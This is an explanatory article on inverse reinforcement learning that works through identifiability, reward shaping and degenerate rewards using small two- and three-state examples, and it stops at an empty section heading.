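# Why it is hard to infer a reward function from behaviour: the subproblems of inverse reinforcement learning

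## The problem of inferring a reward, and its four difficulties

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The task is to find a reward function, a numerical score for each situation the agent can be in, that explains what the agent was observed to do. This reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Engineers use IRL to train robots from human examples and to predict what drivers and pedestrians will do next. Economists work on nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a team inferred travellers' route preferences from 110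 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Some tasks don't require anyone to infer the reward. In chess, it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving is harder because a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane preference, the number of lane changes and the distance from the curb. Abbeel and Ng (2017) point out in the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a hand-written reward has to put a number on each of these trade-offs. Engineers often spend a lot of effort adjusting the numbers until the resulting behaviour looks right. A good driver may not know the numbers, but can easily demonstrate the task by driving for an hour while someone records it.

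### States, actions and values

IRL usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the standard definition, which has five parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; a reward function $R$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Some authors attach the reward to a state, others to a state-action pair or a whole transition.

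One of the smallest worlds in which there is anything to infer has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, "switch" moves it to the other state, and both always work. Each state has a reward, $R(A)$ or $R(B)$, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts in full now, 0.9 as much one step later, and 0.81 as much two steps later. The demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour an observer watches (often called the "expert" in the literature), switches at A and stays at B.

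A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Switch at A, stay at B" is a complete policy for this world. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$ forever:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left( \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \right)$$

Suppose that $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1$. Starting from B, the demonstrator collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Starting from A, it collects nothing on the first step and then reaches B, for a total of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

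The action value $Q$ is the value of taking some action once and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

If the demonstrator stays at A for one step before switching, it gets $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ instead of 9. If it leaves B and comes straight back, it gets $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ instead of 10. Either mistake lowers its return by 0.9. Comparisons like these are enough to check whether a policy is optimal, because a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no action has a higher $Q^{\pi}$ than the one the policy picks (Cevher, 2020, in the lecture course *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*). $V^*$ and $Q^*$ denote the values under an optimal policy.

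An optimal policy ordinarily settles on one action per state and sticks to it. People do not behave like that. Two drivers at the same junction turn different ways, and the same driver turns differently on Tuesday. Under a strictly optimal policy any inferior action has probability zero, so one slip in a recording would rule out the true reward altogether. Much of the field therefore works with a soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

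$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q_\sigma(s,a)/\sigma\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_\sigma(s,a')/\sigma\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a positive number that sets the amount of noise. The values inside the formula also have to allow for the agent's future noise, so a smooth average takes the place of the value of the best action:

$$V_\sigma(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(Q_\sigma(s,a)/\sigma\right), \qquad Q_\sigma(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, V_\sigma(s')$$

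As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the soft-optimal policy approaches the optimal one, and as $\sigma$ grows, it approaches random choice. In the two-state world with rewards 0 and 1, $Q_\sigma$ is always 0.9 higher for the action that leads to B than for the other action. The agent takes the action that leads to B more than 99.9 percent of the time when $\sigma = 0.1$, 71 percent when $\sigma = 1$, and 52 percent when $\sigma = 10$.

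Economists and machine-learning researchers explain the noise in behaviour differently. In the economists' explanation, which Rawat and Rust trace to work from the 1980s, the decision maker always takes the best option, but each option's reward includes a random component that only the decision maker can see, so the choices look random to an observer. In the machine-learning explanation, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which is roughly how unpredictable it is. If the hidden component follows a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, which is bell-like, the two explanations give identical choice probabilities, so observing choices cannot tell them apart. Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more plausible for people, since it is unclear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own choices.

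### A reward in place of a copy

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem roughly as follows: given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment, find the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem for MDPs. The observer knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, sees optimal behaviour, and must infer the reward function $R$. They treated separately the case where the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). They wanted to use the inferred reward to learn a skill from somebody who has it, and to find out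 what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

For the first use, a simpler option is to copy the behaviour without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning does this by treating the recording as a set of worked examples and fitting a function from states to actions. Ng and Russell's reason for inferring the reward instead, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is that it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". On succinctness, Ge's lecture slides *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contrast policies, which are typically very complex, with rewards, which are often short. A driving policy must give an action for every arrangement of cars on the road, while a reward may need only a few weights.

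The two-state world shows why a learned reward can transfer when a copied policy does not. Suppose the actions are swapped, so that "switch" leaves the agent in place and "stay" moves it. An agent that has copied the demonstrator still chooses "switch" at A, so it remains there forever and collects nothing. An agent that has learned $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1$ can work out a new policy and collect 9 starting from A, as before. Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, add that even a slight change, such as a different amount of noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable.

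Economists want to infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that a model that copied past purchases, without inferring the preferences behind them, could not predict what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

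Calling a reward "transferable" overstates what the later literature supports, though. In the rewired world, the second agent had the true reward, whereas an observer has to infer it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that a reward can transfer to new dynamics in principle, but that demonstrations from a single environment leave part of it undetermined. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that robust transfer of a learned reward is not guaranteed, even between environments that are almost alike.

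### One inequality

Written out, the task looks modest. Call the demonstrator's policy $\pi_D$. Find a reward $R$ such that

$$E\left( \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi_D \right) \;\ge\; E\left( \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi \right) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

In words, the demonstrator's policy receives at least as much expected discounted reward as any other policy from the same start. The unknowns are the rewards of the states. For a fixed policy, the expected total is a weighted sum of these rewards, where each state's weight is the expected number of times the policy visits it, with later visits discounted.

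In the two-state world, starting from A, the demonstrator's total is $R(A) + 9R(B)$. An agent that stays at A forever gets $10R(A)$. One that switches at every step gets about $5.26R(A) + 4.74R(B)$. The remaining policy, which stays at A and would switch at B, never reaches B from this start and so also gets $10R(A)$. The whole IRL problem then consists of two conditions:

$$R(A) + 9R(B) \ge 10R(A), \qquad R(A) + 9R(B) \ge 5.26R(A) + 4.74R(B).$$

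Each condition limits the possible reward pairs to one side of a straight line in the plane. The pairs that satisfy every condition form a convex set, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Ge's slides therefore call IRL a convex feasibility problem. This usually helps, because reliable algorithms exist for finding a point in such a set. Here one can find a solution by eye. The pair 0 and 1 works, since 9 is greater than both 0 and 4.74.

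University courses tend to list the problems with this inequality right after introducing it. Shkurti, in the Toronto course *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics*, lists four. First, the left-hand side requires the demonstrator's policy, but the observer has only sample trajectories. Second, the inequality assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Third, it assumes that all the policies on the right-hand side can be enumerated. Fourth, many rewards satisfy it, including $R = 0$, under which every policy has value zero. Ge lists all of these except the enumeration problem. Cevher gives a similar list but describes the computation differently. When the observer knows the full policy, one inequality for each state and action can replace the comparison with every policy, but the learner still has to check all these inequalities for each candidate reward.

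The inverse reinforcement learning problem always has a solution, because $R = 0$ makes every policy optimal. Ge's slides are therefore not strictly correct to list the problem as infeasible when the demonstrator is not optimal. However, a flawed demonstrator can rule out every reward that carries any information, which in practice is no better than having no solution.

The complaints concern different things, and a cure for one often does nothing for the rest. They sort into four subproblems:

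1. The optimal policy is unknown: the observer has a finite recording, possibly of somebody who makes mistakes, and must estimate the left-hand side of the inequality from it.
2. The reward is underspecified: even an observer who knows the complete optimal policy finds many different rewards that satisfy the inequality.
3. Some of those rewards are degenerate: they fit only because they make behaviour that the demonstrator avoided optimal as well.
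4. The search is expensive: even if exactly one reward fitted, finding it could mean comparing the demonstrator with a vast number of policies, or working out the best policy for one candidate reward after another.

The first three difficulties already appear in the two-state world. If a recording begins at B, the demonstrator stays there at every step, so the observer gets no evidence about what it would do at A. Even an observer who knows the whole policy can explain it equally well with rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 5, or −3 and 2. Rewards of 0 and 0 also explain it, but they would explain the opposite policy just as well. The fourth difficulty, the amount of computation the search requires, doesn't appear here because two states and two actions allow only four deterministic policies. That number doubles with every state added.

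Many authors treat underspecification and degeneracy as one problem. Ng and Russell used "degeneracy" for the existence of many rewards that make the observed policy optimal, and Arora and Doshi mention the all-zero reward as an extreme case of ambiguity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL inherently ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same optimal policy, which is underspecification alone. It is useful to separate the two problems because they have different remedies. If an observer requires the demonstrator's policy to be strictly better than the alternatives, this rules out rewards of 0 and 0 but still allows the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 5, and −3 and 2.

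## Many rewards fit the same policy

Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, including what it would do in states it never visits, and knows that this policy is optimal. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption rules out missing data and demonstrator mistakes as sources of uncertainty about the reward. Any uncertainty that remains is due to underspecification, also called ambiguity or non-identifiability.

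### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell worked out the exact answer in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cevher's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a short proof for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ be the column vector of rewards, with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the demonstrator's policy. Let $P_a$ be the same matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state.

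The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. For all states at once, this gives

$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when $\gamma$ is below 1. Its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the number of visits to $s'$ that an agent starting at $s$ can expect to make, with later visits discounted.

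Now compare actions. Taking action $a$ once and then going back to the policy is worth $R + \gamma P_a V$, while the demonstrator's own action is worth $R + \gamma P_\pi V$. The optimality test from the previous section then becomes:

$$R + \gamma P_\pi V \;\ge\; R + \gamma P_a V \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The two $R$s cancel, as Oh shows in the robotics lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because the agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does there. Dividing by $\gamma$ and substituting the formula for $V$ leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

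$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inequality must hold in every row, and $R$ is the only unknown. Each action contributes one inequality per state. Where $a$ is the demonstrator's own action, the inequality is $0 \ge 0$, so only $|S|(|A|-1)$ of them can constrain $R$. With 10 states and 4 actions, that makes 30 inequalities, whereas comparing against every deterministic policy would take about a million.

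In the two-state world, the demonstrator's next state is always B, so

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9 P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Hence $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$ and $V(B) = 10R(B)$. At A, the alternative to switching is to stay at A, so the demonstrator's choice is right if $V(B) \ge V(A)$. At B, the alternative to staying is to go to A, which gives $V(B) \ge V(A)$ again. Both simplify to

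$$R(B) \ge R(A).$$

The two conditions from the previous section simplify to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. On a graph with $R(A)$ on the horizontal axis and $R(B)$ on the vertical axis, the solutions are the points on or above the diagonal, which make up half of the plane.

So we can learn only whether B is at least as good as A from a complete description of the demonstrator's behaviour, not how much better B is. Some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable with strictly optimal demonstrators. A finite world has only finitely many deterministic policies, and every reward makes at least one of them optimal, so some policy must be optimal for infinitely many rewards.

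### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains all reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal in the given environment. For state rewards, Ng and Russell's condition describes this set completely. If $R$ satisfies the condition, so does $2R$ or $100R$, because the condition still holds when both sides are multiplied by a positive number. The sum of two rewards that satisfy it also satisfies it, so the set is a convex cone. It usually looks like a wedge that has its tip at the zero reward and widens without end, although in the two-state world the wedge is so wide that it is a half-plane. The true reward lies somewhere in the cone, but the demonstrator's policy doesn't narrow down where.

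The set grows if the reward may also depend on the action. The immediate rewards then no longer cancel, and the demonstrator might switch at A because it likes B or because it likes switching. Write $r(s,a)$ for a reward of this kind. It belongs to the feasible set if one can find a value $V(s)$ for every state such that

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V(s') \;\le\; V(s),$$

with equality for the action the demonstrator takes. In the two-state world, setting both values to zero shows that a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's choices and −0.9 for the others is feasible. An agent with that reward doesn't care where it is. It only dislikes staying at A and switching at B.

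Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest that an even simpler way to construct such rewards is to give any positive reward to the demonstrator's action in each state and zero to every other action. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, since the demonstrator then gets the largest possible reward at every step, but it can fail if the amounts differ. If the reward is 100 for switching at A and 1 for staying at B, an agent at B can collect 10 by staying forever, or 98.1 by going back to A and then following the demonstrator's policy. Staying at B is therefore not optimal, so this reward is outside the feasible set.

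### Changes that leave the optimal policies alone

Another way to explore the set is to start from one reward that fits and ask which changes to it leave the optimal policies the same.

The simplest change is to multiply the reward by a positive number. This multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so the best policy stays the best in any environment. Cevher's slides allow any nonzero factor, but a negative one would turn the best policy into the worst.

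Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step also doesn't change which policies are optimal, because every policy gains the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10c$ in the two-state world. This relies on the process going on forever. In a maze where the episode ends at the exit, an agent that receives an extra point for each step before the exit has a reason to delay leaving.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the "potential", to each state, and add its discounted change to the reward for each transition:

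$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When the agent moves to $s'$, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to its reward, and at the next step it subtracts $\Phi(s')$. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted by an extra factor of $\gamma$, and the two amounts cancel exactly. Over the whole future, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$. No policy can influence that term, so shaping never changes which policy is best. A constant shift is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

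*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policies in every MDP. It also proved a converse, that any other transformation can lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the MDP. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe the first result as a rediscovery, since Porteus had published transformations of this kind in 1975. They call the converse partial because its proof needs an assumption about the transitions.

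With rewards of 0 at A and 1 at B, the demonstrator's values are 9 and 10. Using these values as the potential produces the following rewards:

- staying at A: $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 9 = -0.9$
- switching from A to B: $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$
- staying at B: $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$
- switching from B to A: $1 + 0.9 \times 9 - 10 = -0.9$

These are the rewards of the agent that only disliked staying at A and switching at B. A preference for a place and a dislike of certain actions are the same reward up to shaping, at least in this environment.

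Shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor if the potential term follows the agent's actual next state, but only in the original environment if someone has averaged over the old next states beforehand. Rawat and Rust therefore don't contradict Ng, Harada and Russell when they write that policy invariance fails under new transition probabilities. As a function of the transition, the shaped reward gives −0.9 for ending up at A and 0 for ending up at B, so an agent that uses it will head for B however someone rewires the actions. As a function of the state and action, it gives −0.9 for "stay" at A and 0 for "switch" at A, values that depend on the old transitions. If somebody swaps the two actions, an agent using these values chooses "switch" at A and remains there.

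Most rewards in the feasible set cannot be produced by scaling, shifting and shaping the original one. This isn't visible in the two-state world, because any pair with $R(B) > R(A)$ is a scaled and shifted version of 0 and 1. For instance, −3 and 2 is five times the original pair, minus 3. A third state is enough to show it. Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C, the agent can move to any room at every step, and the demonstrator always goes to B. Ng and Russell's condition becomes $R(B) \ge R(A)$ and $R(B) \ge R(C)$, which doesn't determine whether A or C has the higher reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9 for A, B and C satisfy the condition, and so do 0.9, 1 and 0. No combination of scaling, shifting and shaping turns one of these into the other. Both give the same best policy while room B is open, but if it is locked, an agent with the first reward goes to C and an agent with the second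 goes to A.

### One free number per state

Everything so far assumed a demonstrator that never errs. For soft-optimal policies, Cao and colleagues found all the rewards that fit. Their starting point is that a soft-optimal policy can be written as

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left( \frac{Q_\sigma(s,a) - V_\sigma(s)}{\sigma} \right).$$

Take logarithms, replace $Q_\sigma(s,a)$ by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and solve for the reward. Whatever the true reward is, it must have the form

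$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') + v(s),$$

where $v$ is the agent's soft value function $V_\sigma$. The observer knows $\pi$, $T$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ but not $v$. One might hope that only one $v$ is consistent with the policy. The theorem rules this out: for any function $v$ whatsoever, the reward given by this formula has $v$ as its soft value function and $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy.

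The proof is a substitution. Under this reward, if the agent values future states according to $v$, the action value $Q_\sigma(s,a)$ is $\sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$. The smooth average over actions is then

$$\sigma \log \sum_a \exp\left( \frac{\sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)}{\sigma} \right) = v(s) + \sigma \log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ solves the equation that defines the soft values. That equation has only one solution, since each round of updating brings any two candidate solutions closer together by at least a factor of $\gamma$.

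Take the two-state world with $\sigma = 1$ and rewards of 0 and 1, where the agent heads for B 71 percent of the time. Three different choices of $v$ give three rewards that all produce exactly this behaviour:

| Action | Probability | $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=0$ | $v(A)=12.41$, $v(B)=13.41$ | $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 29% | −1.24 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Switch at A | 71% | −0.34 | 0 | −9.34 |
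| Stay at B | 71% | −0.34 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Switch at B | 29% | −1.24 | 1 | 8.76 |

The middle reward is the true one. The one on the right looks absurd by comparison, since it gives the agent −9.34 for moving from A to B and +8.76 for moving back. The agent still goes to B 71 percent of the time, because the high value of being at B makes up for the penalty.

The reward on the left is the logarithm of the policy. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits any soft-optimal behaviour perfectly and computing it requires no planning. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that a standard form of IRL, if it searches only among rewards that are logarithms of policies, is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. The resulting reward therefore contains no information beyond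 the policy itself.

A reward for every state and action has $|S||A|$ unknown entries. The policy has $|A|$ probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so it supplies only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $|S|$ free numbers, the values $v(s)$, one for each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknowns, of which the policy fixes 300 and leaves 100 free. A longer recording gives a better estimate of the policy, and so of the 300, but even an endless recording would not determine the other 100.

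Cao and colleagues show that a fixed number of steps doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. If the reward may change over time, the observer can still choose $v$ freely for every state and every step before the last. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have extended the results on identifying rewards to continuous states and actions, so the problem also arises outside tasks with a finite list of states.

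### The economists' version

Economists had reached the same conclusion two decades earlier, for their models of dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002, and restates it in the language of IRL: two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \Phi(s')$$

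for some function $\Phi$ of the state. This is Cao and colleagues' theorem in another form, with $\Phi$ as the difference between the two value functions. It is also potential shaping, apart from the sign of $\Phi$ and the averaging over next states. For a soft-optimal demonstrator in a single known environment, then, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity.

The economists get there by asking how far one can work backwards from choices. Two actions in the same state have probabilities whose ratio depends only on the difference between their values:

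$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q_\sigma(s,a) - Q_\sigma(s,a').$$

An observer can therefore recover every difference in value between actions in the same state, but not the overall level of those values, which is the one missing number per state. Economists often determine this number by assuming they already know the reward of one action in each state.

Rawat and Rust pose a harder version of the problem, in which the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about the transitions are unknown as well. An economist who studies people's savings may not know how patient they are or what they expect to happen to their incomes. The policy then has far fewer independent entries than there are quantities to infer. (The survey describes this as "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.)

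### How much each kind of demonstrator leaves open

Rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, as well as on the state and action, are ambiguous in one more way. The rewards for an action's different outcomes can change without affecting behaviour, as long as their average stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change S′-redistribution. Suppose that a fishing trip succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for a catch and 0 for an empty net has the same average as a reward of 5 either way, so an agent that maximises expected reward is equally willing to go fishing under both. If fish become scarcer, only the first average falls, so the two rewards can lead to different behaviour. An outcome that never happens doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything.

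Skalse and colleagues then classified what three kinds of demonstrator leave undetermined about the reward. The first is strictly optimal. The second follows what they call the maximum causal entropy policy, which is the soft-optimal policy defined in the previous section. The third, called "Boltzmann-rational", uses the same exponential formula but applies it to $Q^*$, the values of a perfectly optimal agent. It sometimes makes mistakes, but it evaluates each action as if it would act optimally from then on.

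For both noisy demonstrators, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution alone. The ambiguity is therefore the same whether or not the agent allows for its own future mistakes.

The class is much larger for the strictly optimal demonstrator. Any reward fits if one can assign values to the states so that the optimal actions achieve those values exactly and every other action falls short by any positive amount. This class resembles the feasible reward set, except that Skalse and colleagues assume the demonstrator sometimes takes each of its optimal actions, so the observer can see which actions are tied. Ng and Russell's condition allows for ties that the demonstrator doesn't show. In the two-state world, the stricter condition requires $R(B) > R(A)$, which excludes the diagonal, where the states are equally good and every policy is optimal.

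The assumption about ties matters. Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a demonstrator may choose only one of several equally good actions, the observer can't in general recover even the correct set of optimal policies.

They also ask what an observer could safely do with a reward that fits. If the demonstrator was noisy in exactly the assumed way, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, as long as the environment stays the same. This is because shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, and S′-redistribution doesn't change it at all. The free numbers $v(s)$ are then harmless, even though the resulting rewards may look absurd.

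A strictly optimal demonstrator gives no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a world with a single state and two actions, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. In the three-room example, both rewards make "always go to B" the best policy, but "always go to A" is better than "always go to C" under only one of them. This difference matters to an observer who wants to know what the demonstrator would settle for, but not to one who only wants to reproduce the best policy in the same rooms.

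### Does a noisy demonstrator give everything away?

Noise in an agent's choices can help an observer distinguish rewards that would make a perfect demonstrator behave identically. If the agent always picks the best action, the observer learns only which action is best. If it picks that action 71 percent of the time, the observer can also infer how much better the action is. With $\sigma = 1$, odds of 71 to 29 mean a difference in value of 0.9. If the rewards were 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, the difference would be 4.5 and the agent would head for B 98.9 percent of the time.

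This part of the argument is right, but it depends on knowing $\sigma$. An agent with rewards of 0 and 5 and $\sigma = 5$ also heads for B 71 percent of the time, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cao and colleagues take $\sigma$ as given. An observer who doesn't know $\sigma$ can again determine the reward only up to a positive factor, and the freedom in $v$ remains.

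Even with $\sigma$ known, the noise measures only differences in $Q_\sigma$, which combines the immediate reward of an action with the value of what follows. At A, switching is worth 0.9 more than staying. The agent may enjoy switching, or it may expect to do well at B. It may even dislike switching intensely but expect to do extremely well at B, as in the right-hand column of the table. These explanations differ in the function $v$, but all produce the same 71 percent, so we cannot infer from the noise how much of the preference comes from immediate reward and how much from future value.

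The observer can sometimes work out the split by assuming more about the reward. If the reward depends only on the state, switching isn't rewarded in itself, so the difference of 0.9 must come entirely from future rewards. That fixes $R(B) - R(A)$ at 1. Kang gives the general condition for recovering state-only rewards up to a constant, which is that the actions must differ enough in where they lead. But the 71 percent doesn't support the state-only assumption, because it is equally compatible with a reward that depends on more than the state.

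The calculation from 71 percent to 0.9 relies heavily on the exponential formula. If the demonstrator's mistakes come from habit or inattention, the same 71 percent may correspond to a much larger or smaller preference. A similar problem arises when people compare two recorded trajectories and say which is better. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, because the error rate depends on how close the two trajectories are in value. They warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise wouldn't have the same effect.

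## Rewards that fit without explaining anything

The simplest degenerate reward is zero everywhere, which makes the actions the demonstrator avoided as good as the ones it took. Any other constant reward has the same effect if the process never ends. In the two-state world, a reward of 7 in both states gives all four policies a return of 70.

In the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mario Martin attributes this to the observer having only positive examples. A recording shows what the demonstrator did but doesn't mark the alternatives as worse, so it is consistent with a reward under which everything is equally good. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes the same weakness in inverse optimisation, the wider field of inferring objectives from observed decisions.

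Normalising the reward only partly helps. If the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, they cannot all be zero, but they can still all be equal, such as 0.5 and 0.5 when there are two. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) normalise in this way in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, and this still allows the reward that is equal for every state-action pair.

Banning constant rewards isn't enough either if the reward can depend on the transition. Suppose we apply potential shaping to the zero reward, with a potential of 0 at A and 10 at B. The agent now gets 9 for moving from A to B, −1 for staying at B, −10 for going back and 0 for staying at A. An agent that starts at A gets a discounted total of 0 whatever it does. Like the zero reward, the shaped reward therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one behaviour over another, even though it seems to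 strongly favour reaching B.

### What is left after removing them

In the two-state world, banning degenerate rewards rules out those with $R(A) = R(B)$, but the reward function is still underspecified. For example, the ban allows both $R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1$ and $R(A) = 0, R(B) = 100$. If moving from A to B carried a penalty of 50, an agent with the first reward function would stay at A, while an agent with the second would move to B.

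The two problems also differ in size, because the degenerate pairs form only a line at the edge of the half-plane of feasible pairs. An observer who picked a feasible reward at random would almost never pick a degenerate one. But algorithms don't pick at random. Kim and colleagues note that a linear programming solver given only the optimality constraints may well return a degenerate reward, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule.

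A reward function can also be partly degenerate. In the three-room world, where the demonstrator always goes to B, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C explain why it avoids C but not why it prefers B to A. A check for constant rewards would miss this because the three rewards are not all equal.

For some behaviour, none of the rewards that fit explain it. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world switches in both states. Its choice at A requires B to be at least as valuable as A, and its choice at B requires A to be at least as valuable as B, so only constant rewards fit. Or suppose a demonstrator in the three rooms walks back and forth between A and B, and goes to A whenever it finds itself in C. Then $R(A) = R(B) \ge R(C)$, so every reward that fits makes walking between A and B no better than standing still in either room. The demonstrator may like walking, but a reward that depends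 only on the room can't express that.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort finite problems with state rewards into three cases: only the zero reward fits, nonzero rewards fit but always leave a tie, or some reward makes the demonstrator's policy strictly best. Taken literally, the first case never occurs, because every constant state reward also fits. If "zero" is read as "constant", the case does occur, and the demonstrator who always switches is an example.

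Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) give a less artificial example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. Their agent chases a single rewarded square on a 48×48 grid, and each time it gets there the reward shifts to another square. No fixed reward accounts for all 2,022 recorded moves, and they warn that fitting one to the whole recording is likely to return a reward of zero. They instead split the recording at the 48 moments when the reward shifted and solved each piece separately, locating the reward correctly every time. They gave the algorithm the times of these shifts, but an observer of a real animal would have to detect them.

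### Constant rewards when episodes can end

A constant reward stops being degenerate if the agent can end the episode. Suppose an agent in a corridor can leave through a door in two steps and receives −1 for each step until it leaves. Leaving directly gives a return of $-(1 + 0.9) = -1.9$, and never leaving gives −10. A constant reward of −1 therefore explains why a demonstrator walks straight to the door. A constant reward of +1 doesn't fit this behaviour, because it rewards delay, as in the maze.

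The exception disappears once the final state is included. An agent that has left the corridor stays in a final state with a reward of 0, so the full reward is −1 in the corridor and 0 outside, which isn't constant. Software that omits the final state from its list of states and then rejects constant rewards as degenerate would reject the correct reward.

### Ng and Russell's first algorithm

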